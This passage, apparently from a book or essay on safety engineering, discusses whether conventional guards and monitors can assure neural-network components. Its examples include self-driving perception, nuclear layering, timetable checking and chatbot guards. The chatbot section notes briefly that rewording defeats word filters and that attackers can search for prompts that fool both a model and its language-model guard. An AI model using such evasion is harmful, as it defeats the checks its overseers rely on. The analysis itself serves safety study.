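The main objection to relying on guards is that a guard may need a neural network of its own, and then it needs as much assurance as the component it guards. Aircraft can measure their altitude with instruments that contain no network, but no simple instrument detects the pedestrians a self-driving car has to avoid. Cofer similarly lists as a potential problem that engineers may be unable to build monitors that are easier to verify than the network.

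Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional means from guards that depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A conventional program can check a car's planned manoeuvre against the positions of everything nearby, but if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that would hit them can still pass the check.

Perception can also fail in less obvious ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

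A guard could do without object recognition by braking for anything solid that the radar detects ahead. Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars works roughly this way, though some versions use machine learning. It protects against only some kinds of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

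One reply is to use several layers, so that the learned ones need not be as reliable. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that acts when the plant drifts from normal conditions, and a shutdown system that guarantees safety. In a car, a second perception system, different from the main one, could detect hazards early and change lanes, leaving a simple emergency brake as the last resort. The second system doesn't have to be highly reliable, because its job is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. This is a sensible design, but the safety claim then covers only the accidents that the emergency brake can prevent.

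Narrowing the conditions of use can make the simple guard more capable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a small operating domain. One might use radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and another might use conventional image processing with speed control on a motorway. The component that recognises which domain the car is in also needs assurance, but its task seems easier than recognising pedestrians. Designers can go further and change the service itself. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for instance, doesn't need sophisticated perception.

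For some tasks, a guard can check the network's answer without perceiving anything. If a network proposes a timetable, a conventional program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same track at the same time, regardless of how the network produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby extend this to plans, software and physical designs, which engineers already have tools to analyse. But a simulator built for ordinary aircraft may give wrong results for a lopsided one, and a network may well propose a design that unusual.

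Rueß and Burton (2022) agree in *Safe AI* that a conventional safe channel with a monitored switch can take the learned component off the safety-critical path. But they think this works only for a rather small class of systems, and not for highly autonomous ones in open surroundings. The examples support them, since the firmest guarantees are for a jet that has to stay inside a block of airspace and a reactor that can always shut down.

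### When the harm is in the answer

In those cases, the limit can be measured and there is a safe action to take when it is reached. A chatbot can refuse to answer as its safe action, but no instrument measures how close an answer is to being dangerous. A program can block listed words with certainty, much as a projection layer blocks listed commands, but a user can still get a dangerous recipe in other words.

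The same text can also be harmless or harmful depending on its use. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to rewrite a passage. The guard cannot determine whether the user is improving their own writing in a second language or disguising plagiarism. They conclude that guards based on general rules, such as ethical principles, can provide only weak assurance, because applying the rules requires an accurate model of the situation. A guard that evaluates meaning will in practice be another language model, so it may fail on the same inputs as the chatbot. An attacker can also search for prompts that defeat both.

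Restricting the task also helps here. A system that gives medical advice doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its developers can block the whole subject and accept some unnecessary refusals. Blocking subjects doesn't prevent wrong medical advice, which is hard to distinguish from correct advice using a program without medical knowledge.

Developers often rely on a person to catch such errors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore an automated adviser or to trust it completely. Even experts can stick to a mistaken view of what is happening. In 1989 the pilots of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth in England smelled smoke and mistakenly shut down the working engine, although several instruments correctly indicated that the other one was failing. The plane crashed, and 47 people died.

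Threat assessment shows that preventing a system from taking a dangerous action is different from ensuring that its answers are correct. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a written specification defined which radar reflections counted as a threat, so anyone could check a program's answer against it. A system that advises officers whether an attack is under way has no such definition. Engineers can prevent its output from launching anything directly, just as a strong link keeps stray energy from a warhead's detonators. But a strong link opens when a person supplies the right signal, even if that person is acting on a false warning.
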